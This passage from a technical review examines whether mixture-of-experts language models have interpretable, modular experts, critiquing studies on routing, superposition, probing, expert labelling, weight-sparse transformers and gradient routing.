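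Similar scores do not imply similar vectors. The vector (5, 5) is far from (3, 1) but gets the same score, because the two differ only along a direction that does not affect this expert's score. In measurements on five models, tokens with similar vectors always had similar scores, but tokens with different vectors sometimes did too. Similar vectors are therefore not necessary for similar expert use, although the paper's abstract describes them as both necessary and sufficient.

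They are not strictly sufficient either, because the router selects only the k experts with the highest scores. If two experts near the cut-off have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the vector can determine which one is selected. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the directions in which the vectors varied least, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

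This account can explain why developers see domain specialisation without assuming that any expert handles a particular subject. Mathematical texts and ordinary web pages produce different vectors, so they tend to activate different experts. It also explains why context affects routing. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or computer code. The overlap shrank in later layers, where the vector contains more information from the surrounding text. OpenMoE's developers had reported that routing hardly depends on context, a result that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to too little training.

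They conclude that specialisation is a property of the model's representations, not of its routing. But the bound can't establish whether the representations shape the routing or the routing shapes the representations. Training adjusts the router and the earlier layers together, so the earlier layers may separate two kinds of token partly because the router sends them to different experts.

### How load balancing changes what the router can use

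Load balancing also affects which similarities count. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick model each token's vector as

h_i = μ + ξ_i,

where μ is a part that all the tokens share and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. Suppose there are two experts, and μ alone adds 3 to the score of one and 1 to the score of the other. Every token then starts with a bias towards the same expert. A load-balancing loss penalises this, and the router can remove the bias by learning weights for which μ adds the same amount, say 2, to both scores. The shared part then has no effect on the choice, and only ξ_i matters.

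The proof assumes small scores and a router that training adjusts only for balance, so real routers should show the effect only partly. In gpt-oss-20b, which had a load-balancing loss, the tokens' vectors became more alike in deeper layers, but the router responded less to what they shared and kept its choices varied. Two models without such a loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, did not show this weaker response. This is only suggestive, because their developers also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

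The features that tokens share depend on which texts the loss covers. If it covers a small batch of mostly medical texts, medicine is one of those features, and the loss discourages the router from using it. This may be why earlier researchers found that experts lost their specialisation by topic when developers balanced the load over small batches. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that if a batch covers few subjects and the router has to use all the experts evenly, it must spread each subject's tokens over many of them. Balancing the load can therefore work against the specialisation by subject that many people expect.

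### Overlap between solutions to the same problem

If experts specialised in particular mathematical ideas, two solutions to the same problem should activate the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this by running solutions from 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routed tokens. They then measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

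When different models solved the same problem, the routing of their solutions overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model solved different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. A model's way of writing therefore affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

All 30 problems were mathematical, so this does not refute specialisation by broad domain. The figure of 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets were, so the comparison between conditions is more informative. Two random sets would overlap by 60% on average if each contained three-quarters of all experts, but by about 14% if each contained a quarter.

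Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but different experts while it generated its responses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this model's final layers prepare the opening words of its reply, which are similar for most prompts. A study that records routing only at the end of a prompt, as the standing committee study did, could therefore overestimate how much different subjects share experts. This can't fully explain the committees, since they also appeared in early layers and in other models.

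### Unrelated features in one expert

Two tokens can share an expert because their vectors are similar, but this doesn't mean that all the tokens reaching an expert are similar. Lasy and colleagues point out that language contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. They call these categories micro-domains and compare two hypotheses. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, they are mostly unrelated.

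An expert might specialise in several unrelated micro-domains because of load balancing, but also for a reason that resembles the argument for superposition in neurons. A token about spices is seldom also about programming, so the expert could apply a different calculation to each topic without much interference.

To compare the hypotheses, they used sparse autoencoders to split tokens' vectors into features:

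1. For each expert, estimate how much each feature raises the expert's score relative to the score it needs to enter the top k.
2. Select the 20 features that most specifically support the choice of that expert.
3. Have a language model describe each feature, and group the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

Under the domain hypothesis, an expert's 20 features would all fall in one cluster. If they were selected at random from 50 equally large clusters, they would fall in about 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − 0.98^20)). The actual average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus somewhat more related than a random selection, but far too varied to form one subject. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, punctuation in code and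 mathematics, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

This comparison is rough. Predicting exactly one cluster is too strict, since even an expert that specialises in medicine might have features in separate clusters for anatomy and drugs. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance. Redistributing the actual features among the experts at random would give a fairer baseline. Even so, 11 clusters would be hard to reconcile with a single coherent subject.

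Lasy and colleagues then used the features to explain the routing in words. Their method, RouterInterp, gives a language model examples of text in which a feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The language model writes a description of the expert, and another model uses this description to predict which new passages contain tokens that the router sent to that expert. The explanation score is the F1 score of these predictions, which combines the share of predicted passages that were correct with the share of passages containing such tokens that the model found.

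| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting that every passage activates the expert | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The improvement over token lists is evidence that experts respond to more than a token's identity. But the scores are still far from 1. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions identified 64% of the relevant passages, and fewer than half of the passages they identified were relevant. Part of the loss occurs when the language model turns features into words. Predictions made directly from the features scored 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, though on single tokens instead of passages.

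The features also describe only an expert's inputs. An expert that responds to unrelated inputs might perform the same operation on all of them, as the "John" neuron in Llama did. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

A model could have neurons that specialise in a subject even if they aren't grouped by expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which depends on its activation, its output weights and the weight the router gives to its expert. Then they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine,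 Chinese and code.

Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, and random selections would share about 6%. Part of the difference arises because texts of the same kind use the same experts, but a difference of 22 to 40 percentage points remained when the number of neurons from each expert was held constant.

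For each kind of text, 13–23% of the experts each held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that kind alone, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. The router also sent these experts a larger share of the tokens from their own kind of text than from other kinds, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Most experts still served several kinds. Domain preferences can therefore exist even if no expert is dedicated to a single domain, which helps explain why some developers found these preferences and others found none.

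The format of a task also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks with similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. The standing committee study used multiple-choice questions for every subject, which may be another reason the subjects appeared to share so many experts.

### What each study measured

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different stages of the same process:

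| Study | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Routing weight at the end of a prompt | A few experts rank highly in nearly every exam subject |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | How routing depends on the token's vector | Similar vectors get similar scores, whatever the subject |
| Lasy and colleagues | Which features lead the router to select an expert | An expert's top 20 features cover about 11 of 50 clusters |
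| Zhou and colleagues | How much the neurons inside experts contribute to the output | Groups of neurons favour a domain but spread over mixed experts |

A single expert could fit all four findings. It might receive a large weight at the end of every exam question, respond to both injuries and electronics elsewhere, and contain many of the neurons that matter most for medical text. The studies found some association between experts and subjects, so routing is not arbitrary, but none found experts that each handle only one subject.

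### An expert against the four tests

We can use these results to score a typical expert on each test of modularity. The scores apply to whole experts and to functions such as handling medical text.

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent disruptability | Not established | Removing an expert is easy, but these studies do not report a double dissociation between two typical experts |
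| One-to-one mapping | Fails | An expert handles many unrelated features, and a subject uses many experts |
| Informational encapsulation | Fails | An expert receives the token's whole vector, including information from the surrounding text |
| Independent evolvability | Doubtful | Experts have separate weights, but training adjusts them using a shared error |

Better evidence could change the result for disruptability. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after researchers removed half of its experts, and other work in which disabling a few experts changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. Both results concern selected groups of experts, so they provide little information about a typical expert.

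Independent evolvability was one of the original reasons for using experts. Jacobs and colleagues recognised that training experts on the error of their blended output makes each expert's training depend on what the others produce, so in 1991 they compared each expert's output with the correct answer separately. If the correct answer is 10, training then always lowers the output of an expert that produces 12, whatever the others produce. Current mixture-of-experts language models add up the outputs of the chosen experts and train on the error of the final prediction, which brings back the dependence that the 1991 design removed.

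In the training histories that Zhou and colleagues examined, an expert could change internally while its importance relative to the others stayed much the same. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's main training phase, the rankings of experts by importance had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. The small changes among neurons added up over the whole phase, and the correlation between their first and last rankings was only 0.34. But all the experts were learning at once, so these results do not show whether one could change alone.

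A direct test would be to train one expert on one kind of text and measure the model's performance on the other kinds the expert handles. For the expert in gpt-oss-20b that responds to both injuries and electronic components, this would mean training it further on circuit diagrams and checking whether the model then processes medical notes differently.

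## Whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret

Even if an expert handles many unrelated things, it could be easier to understand than a layer of a dense network. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that it is. Their argument has four steps:

1. Sparse routing reduces the pressure for superposition, because features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other.
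2. The neurons inside experts therefore respond to fewer unrelated things.
3. The router sends each expert a narrower range of inputs than a dense layer receives.
4. An expert with clean neurons and narrow inputs does something that one sentence can describe.

If all four steps hold, researchers could describe OLMoE with 1,024 labels, one per expert, instead of about a million, one per expert neuron.

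### Superposition in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the first step on networks small enough for them to measure superposition directly. The input is a list of 100 numbers, each standing for one feature and usually zero. A dense network compresses the list x into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

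Each column of W gives the direction of one feature. The column's length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition. For example, the three colours stored in two neurons give a value of 1.5.

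In the mixture-of-experts versions, each expert has its own W, and a router picks k experts for each input. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the total at 20 dimensions but divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features per dimension were highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

Mixture-of-experts representations are cleaner partly because they store fewer features. A network with 20 dimensions and one feature per dimension leaves out about 80 of the 100 features. The dense network reconstructed the input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

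The trend across the three versions is also hard to interpret. The share of experts in use stayed between 20% and 25%, so the comparison varied the number and width of the experts, not the sparsity of routing. The measure itself is ambiguous too:

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ p_e ‖W_e‖² / m,

where m is the number of dimensions per expert. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that the network uses expert e and as the expert's average mixing weight. The probabilities add up to k, but the mixing weights add up to 1, so with mixing weights the formula would understate superposition by a factor of k. Experts that each stored two features per dimension would score only 0.4 if k were 5. Since k rose from 1 to 2 to 5 along with the number of experts, this could account for some of the trend. It doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four experts,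 where k was 1.

They did vary the sparsity of routing in even smaller networks, with two or three features and up to three experts. Most of these experts stored the feature under study with less overlap than the dense network did. The first step therefore has some support, but only in networks with artificial, independent features and no attention.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Their compressed layer has no activation function, so rotating it would leave the output unchanged, and nothing in the set-up encourages features to line up with neurons. Their results therefore don't show whether real experts have cleaner neurons.

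### Probing with one neuron

Herbst and colleagues investigated this with k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept:

1. Collect tokens that fit the concept, such as verbs, and an equal number that don't.
2. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activations on the two groups.
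3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, and train a linear classifier on them alone.
4. Calculate the classifier's F1 score on tokens it has not seen.

If one neuron scores as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If the score keeps rising with more neurons, the information is spread across them.

Herbst and colleagues used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts from LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 from computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They compared six dense models (two OLMo models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-3B and Pythia-12B) with six mixture-of-experts models:

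| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Active share | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 25% | 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 24 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 66 | 6 | 9% | 28 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 6% | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6% | 48 |

For each concept and each k from 1 to 64, the researchers trained a probe on every dense layer and every expert, and reported the best probe. The experts often came close to their top score with a single neuron. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and caught up somewhat as k increased. The pattern held for all four groups of concepts.

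OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about the same total number of parameters but uses several times as many for each token, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral scored noticeably lower than sparser models such as Qwen3. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that sparser routing makes neurons cleaner.

A neuron can score highly as a detector of one feature without being monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test sample to affect the score. Other neurons detected particular compound words almost perfectly but also fired on many unrelated phrases.

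A low score does not prove superposition either, because a dense model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online text capitalized for emphasis, but no single neuron for capital letters in general. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in dense models have one main function, there may also be less difference in interpretability between dense and mixture-of-experts models to explain.

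### Tokens that the router has already sorted

Each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, whereas a dense layer's probe used all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router had already coarsely filtered the tokens, and explain that they wanted to measure the representation inside the expert. This is reasonable, since a neuron that never receives German text can't confuse German with anything else.

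But the filter can inflate the scores. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that labels every token a verb scores 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced sample. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the samples after filtering them.

The filter also excludes the examples that an expert never receives. If an expert receives one-eighth of all verbs, and one of its neurons fires on exactly those, the neuron scores 1 on the expert's own tokens but 0.22 on the full sample. Other experts may have their own verb neurons. Detecting all verbs would then take many neurons, even if each one fired only on verbs.

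One way to check would be to repeat the probes on all the tokens, counting a neuron's activation as zero whenever its expert is not running. Herbst and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The best of 6,144 experts

Herbst and colleagues report only the best probe for each concept, to compare the most interpretable part of each model and avoid looking in the wrong layer. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to probe and the dense Qwen3-4B has only 36 layers, so the mixture-of-experts model is more likely to have a probe that scores well by luck.

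Small samples make this worse. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and about 78 of them would be used for testing. Suppose that every probe has a true accuracy of 80% and that their errors are independent. The best of 6,144 probes, each tested on 78 tokens, would typically score about 95%, while the best of 36 dense-layer probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%. This shows that selection alone could produce a large difference, though it doesn't estimate the actual bias, because real probes differ in quality and their errors are partly related.

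The trend with sparsity has the same weakness, because sparser models tend to have more experts and send fewer tokens to each. Mixtral has only 256 experts, and each receives a quarter of the tokens on average. The OLMo comparison has this problem too, since OLMoE has 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 layers.

Herbst and colleagues do not address this objection, although it would be easy to test. They could choose the best probe on one set of tokens and score it on another, and divide the dense layers into as many random groups of neurons as there are experts. Until someone does this, their results suggest that experts have cleaner neurons, but not by how much.

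### Narrow inputs and narrow outputs

For the third step, Herbst and colleagues cite earlier research on routing, but they also measured how unusual each expert's tokens are. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the mix that an expert receives with the average mix in its layer. The score is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. They did the same for the tokens whose probability the expert's output raises. Three experts in OLMoE had these scores:

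| What the expert does, according to its label | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes brackets in LaTeX | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Completes terms from role-playing games | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Handles Asian and African names | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The expert for brackets receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, and even the expert for names has input scores far below 1, though they were among the highest in the model. By this measure, the router narrows the range of inputs only slightly. But the measure ignores context. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", but a word's vector in a game manual differs from its vector in a recipe.

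In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with fine clusters than with broad ones. Herbst and colleagues infer that these experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. But an expert that promoted several unrelated groups of tokens would produce the same pattern, because the groups would be spread across the broad clusters and concentrated in a few fine ones. The scores are therefore equally consistent with the evidence that experts bundle unrelated features.

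The first step of the argument may even weaken the fourth, because Lasy and colleagues also cite avoiding interference as one reason that experts combine unrelated features. An expert's weights could then represent each feature cleanly even though the expert's inputs had little in common. An expert whose neurons each have one function isn't necessarily simple, since a thousand such neurons could give it a thousand functions.

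### One sentence per expert

To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues first had to determine when it was most active. The router's choice is not enough, because a chosen expert may output almost nothing. They therefore multiplied the expert's routing weight by the length of its output vector, which gives the size of its contribution to the residual stream. The labelling had three stages:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens in passages of 32 tokens, and keep the 40 passages where the expert's contribution peaks highest.
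2. Show 20 of them to a language model, along with the tokens that the expert promotes most at its peaks, and ask for a description of 3 to 12 words.
3. Ask a language model which of 20 new passages fit the description. Ten come from the remaining peaks, and ten are passages where other experts were active.

Researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE and Qwen3. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9.

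These labels describe an expert only at its peaks. The 40 passages are about 0.06% of the total, while an average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens. Lasy and colleagues tested labels made by the same method on passages drawn from everything the router sent to an expert, with 15 positive examples for every 85 negative ones. The average F1 was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts scored zero. Lasy and colleagues also used stricter scoring, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from what experts do outside their peaks.

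In one of the failures that Herbst and colleagues describe, the language model labeled an expert as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the expert's 20 passages contained "i.e.". But the expert also promoted the endings of "Answers" after "An" and "jungle" after "j", and it was active in file paths and web addresses.

### Whether the labels predict behaviour

A label could describe an expert's inputs correctly even if the expert had little influence on the output. To test for this, Herbst and colleagues took 30 experts from OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases for each, based only on the expert's label. In one test case, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should be active on "the" and promote "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct effect on the logit of the target word.

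In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight, but OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, which is unremarkable because an expert with average use would be absent from 87.5% of tokens. The labels still predict routing much better than chance, and the first-place rankings are some evidence that the experts shift the output in the expected direction.

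Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't ablate any experts. They recommend ablations as a further check on such labels. A direct effect leaves out compensation by later layers, as in the Hydra effect. The test cases also came from the labels, so they could not reveal functions the labels had missed.

### Experts with assigned roles

Some developers assign roles to experts before training instead of labelling them afterwards. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine different kinds of data, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. One expert handles what is unique to each kind of data, another what they share, and another what emerges only from their combination. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the experts to keep to these roles.

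An explanation in this study is a ranking of the parts of an input by their importance to the prediction. It is faithful if removing the top-ranked parts changes the prediction a lot (comprehensiveness) and keeping only those parts changes it little (sufficiency). Kim and colleagues compared both effects with those of randomly chosen parts, so a larger gap is better. They also tried a penalty for similarity between the experts' internal representations. On a dataset of app screens, the results were:

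| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Both | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Assigning roles made the explanations more faithful only when combined with the penalty, and the results varied widely between the three training runs. Kim and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength from 18 values, partly by its effect on comprehensiveness in a separate validation set, which gave these networks an advantage over those without a penalty. They found similar improvements on two other datasets and in a standard sparse network without assigned roles.

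They also tested whether the experts did what their roles implied, using artificial problems that required a known kind of information. On problems that could be solved only by combining both kinds of data, the expert assigned to combinations received 16% of the routing weight without the penalty and 27% with it. An even split among the four experts would have given it 25%, so its name was a poor guide to how the network solved these problems.

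### What a complete set of labels would leave unexplained

Accurate labels for every expert in a language model would describe what each expert does once the router has chosen it, but not why the router chose it over the others. The router's choice depends on the other experts' scores and on many features at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues predicted the router's choices with an F1 of only 0.28 from one feature per token, compared with 0.79 from 128 features.

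Attention would remain unexplained too. The role-playing expert can respond to "and" in a game manual only because attention has already brought in the context. The expert's label doesn't identify which earlier words mattered or which attention heads carried the information.

The labels would also not explain how experts work together. In each of its 16 layers, OLMoE routes a token to 8 of 64 experts, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. The chosen experts' outputs may reinforce or cancel one another, and together they change the next router's input. Herbst and colleagues propose future research to map how routers link experts into longer computations. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the set of experts chosen for a token, or the token's path through the layers, may be easier to interpret than a single expert.

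## Networks designed or trained to have readable modules

Labels added after training often fit an expert poorly, so some researchers change the training to make readable parts more likely. They restrict the network's connections, control which weights learn from which examples, or assign functions to parts in advance.

### Penalising long connections

In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. The penalty resembles the connection cost in Clune and colleagues' simulated evolution, but it works with gradient descent. According to Salatiello, the method produced networks with sparse streams of information that still reused useful features.

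Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow. They placed each layer's neurons in a row and gave every weight w, between neurons at distance d, a penalty proportional to

log(1 + (d − d_s)|w|),

where d_s adjusts how much length matters compared with size. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. If d − d_s is 1, two weights of size 1 cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while one weight of size 2 costs log 3, or about 1.10. A penalty on absolute size alone would charge 2 in both cases.

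At intervals during training, the procedure also moves heavily connected neurons to other positions in their layer if this lowers the total penalty. Each neuron keeps its weights, so the network's calculation stays the same, but the important connections become shorter and training can keep them with a smaller penalty.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and steered an agent around a small grid. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. Under a strong penalty, the network split into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement. A three-dimensional version of the task produced three modules. Soligo and colleagues checked what the modules did by changing their weights directly.

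At the strongest penalty settings, no connections remained between the modules, so each could use only the inputs wired to it. This strict encapsulation is visible in a diagram of the network. However, the agent succeeded somewhat less often, and the network relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, likely in part because an agent needs both coordinates of an obstacle to know whether it is in the way. The penalty may therefore have made the network easier to read partly by reducing its use of obstacle positions, which can't be handled one direction at a time.

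In another task, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two. Both modules stayed connected to the input that identified the correct key, no matter how strong the penalty was. Sharing this input does not violate encapsulation, because both directions of movement require it.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. If a neuron has only a few connections, training can't easily spread one concept over many coordinates of the residual stream. The design is therefore meant to produce a one-to-one mapping between concepts and single neurons or coordinates. The stream's individual coordinates can also be meaningful,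 because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

What Gao and colleagues mainly measured was the size of the circuit that each task needs:

1. Choose a task with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. Learn a mask that keeps some nodes (neurons and individual channels) and fixes all the others at their average activation.
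3. Keep as few nodes as possible while the loss on the task stays at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Count the connections between the remaining nodes.

Across 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. To show that the circuits can be disrupted independently, a researcher would also have to check that ablating each one spares the other 19 tasks.

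Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They therefore chose three circuits that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

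The circuit for closing lists provides better evidence of understanding. A nested list in Python must end with two brackets and a flat list with one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

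Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. The researchers could also cause errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. In this case, people could use the explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, which finding a small circuit would not have shown by itself.

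Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that nobody will be able to build frontier models this way. In the circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other tasks.

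### Circuits that pruning can create

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with three English-language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, and some sparse models also did on the third. Drori then asked whether the circuits matched what the complete models do.

One test used a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

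In another test, each prompt mentioned two people, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only this shortcut, which fails if both people have the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time on such prompts, so it must have used a different method. Some nodes also had different roles in the two models, including one that was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the complete one.

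Pruning can produce such circuits because it fixes very many nodes at once and can choose them so that their effects cancel out. It can also exploit the model's final rescaling of the residual stream. A pruned model writes less to the stream, and the rescaling amplifies what remains. When Drori held the rescaling at its normal values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

These results are evidence against circuit size as a measure of understanding, but not much evidence about sparse training itself. Drori also ablated nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than the average values that Gao and colleagues used, but concedes that average values might have given more faithful circuits. This objection doesn't affect the prediction about long lists, which came true in an unpruned model. A researcher who replied to Drori's post proposed a stricter test, which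 is to remove random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, since a circuit that really performs the task should keep working whichever of those nodes are missing.

### Single weights and existing models

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures interpretability by having a language model describe when a single weight matters, then checking the description on new text. The descriptions passed for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers, a far larger share than in dense models. The study also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the total uninformative. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if nobody can explain any weight that affects the output.

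Most people who want to understand a model already have a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in four-layer models, so they show only that the translation can work. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids training a sparse model by factorising a dense model's weights into sparse parts.

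### Controlling which weights learn

A developer can also leave the network's connections unchanged and restrict what each part learns. In ordinary training, the error on an example adjusts every weight that contributed to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the corrections that flow back through chosen neurons by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the correction through, and a mask of 0 blocks it. The mask has no effect on the output for that example.

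In the earlier case, two parts contribute 4 and 3 to an output that should be 10. If the training example concerns viruses and the mask blocks the second part, only the first part learns from it. But the second part still contributes 3, which changes the size of the error and therefore affects what the first part learns. The method aims at independent disruptability, because knowledge confined to a known part of the network should be removable by deleting that part.

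Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then restores them. They routed the training updates from digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and those from digits 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on large values. A new decoder given only the second half could restore digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for all the others. Training a network on only one group of digits did not produce this separation, since its encoding also worked well for the other group.

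The next test used a language model with 303 million parameters. The researchers routed the corrections for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in 13 layers. This coordinate would normally have had no special meaning, but it came to represent California and related words, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon". Adding one number to it made the model write about California.

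Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". They suggest that once one part of the network has learned something useful, it also reduces the error on similar unlabelled examples, so the other parts receive weaker corrections from those examples.

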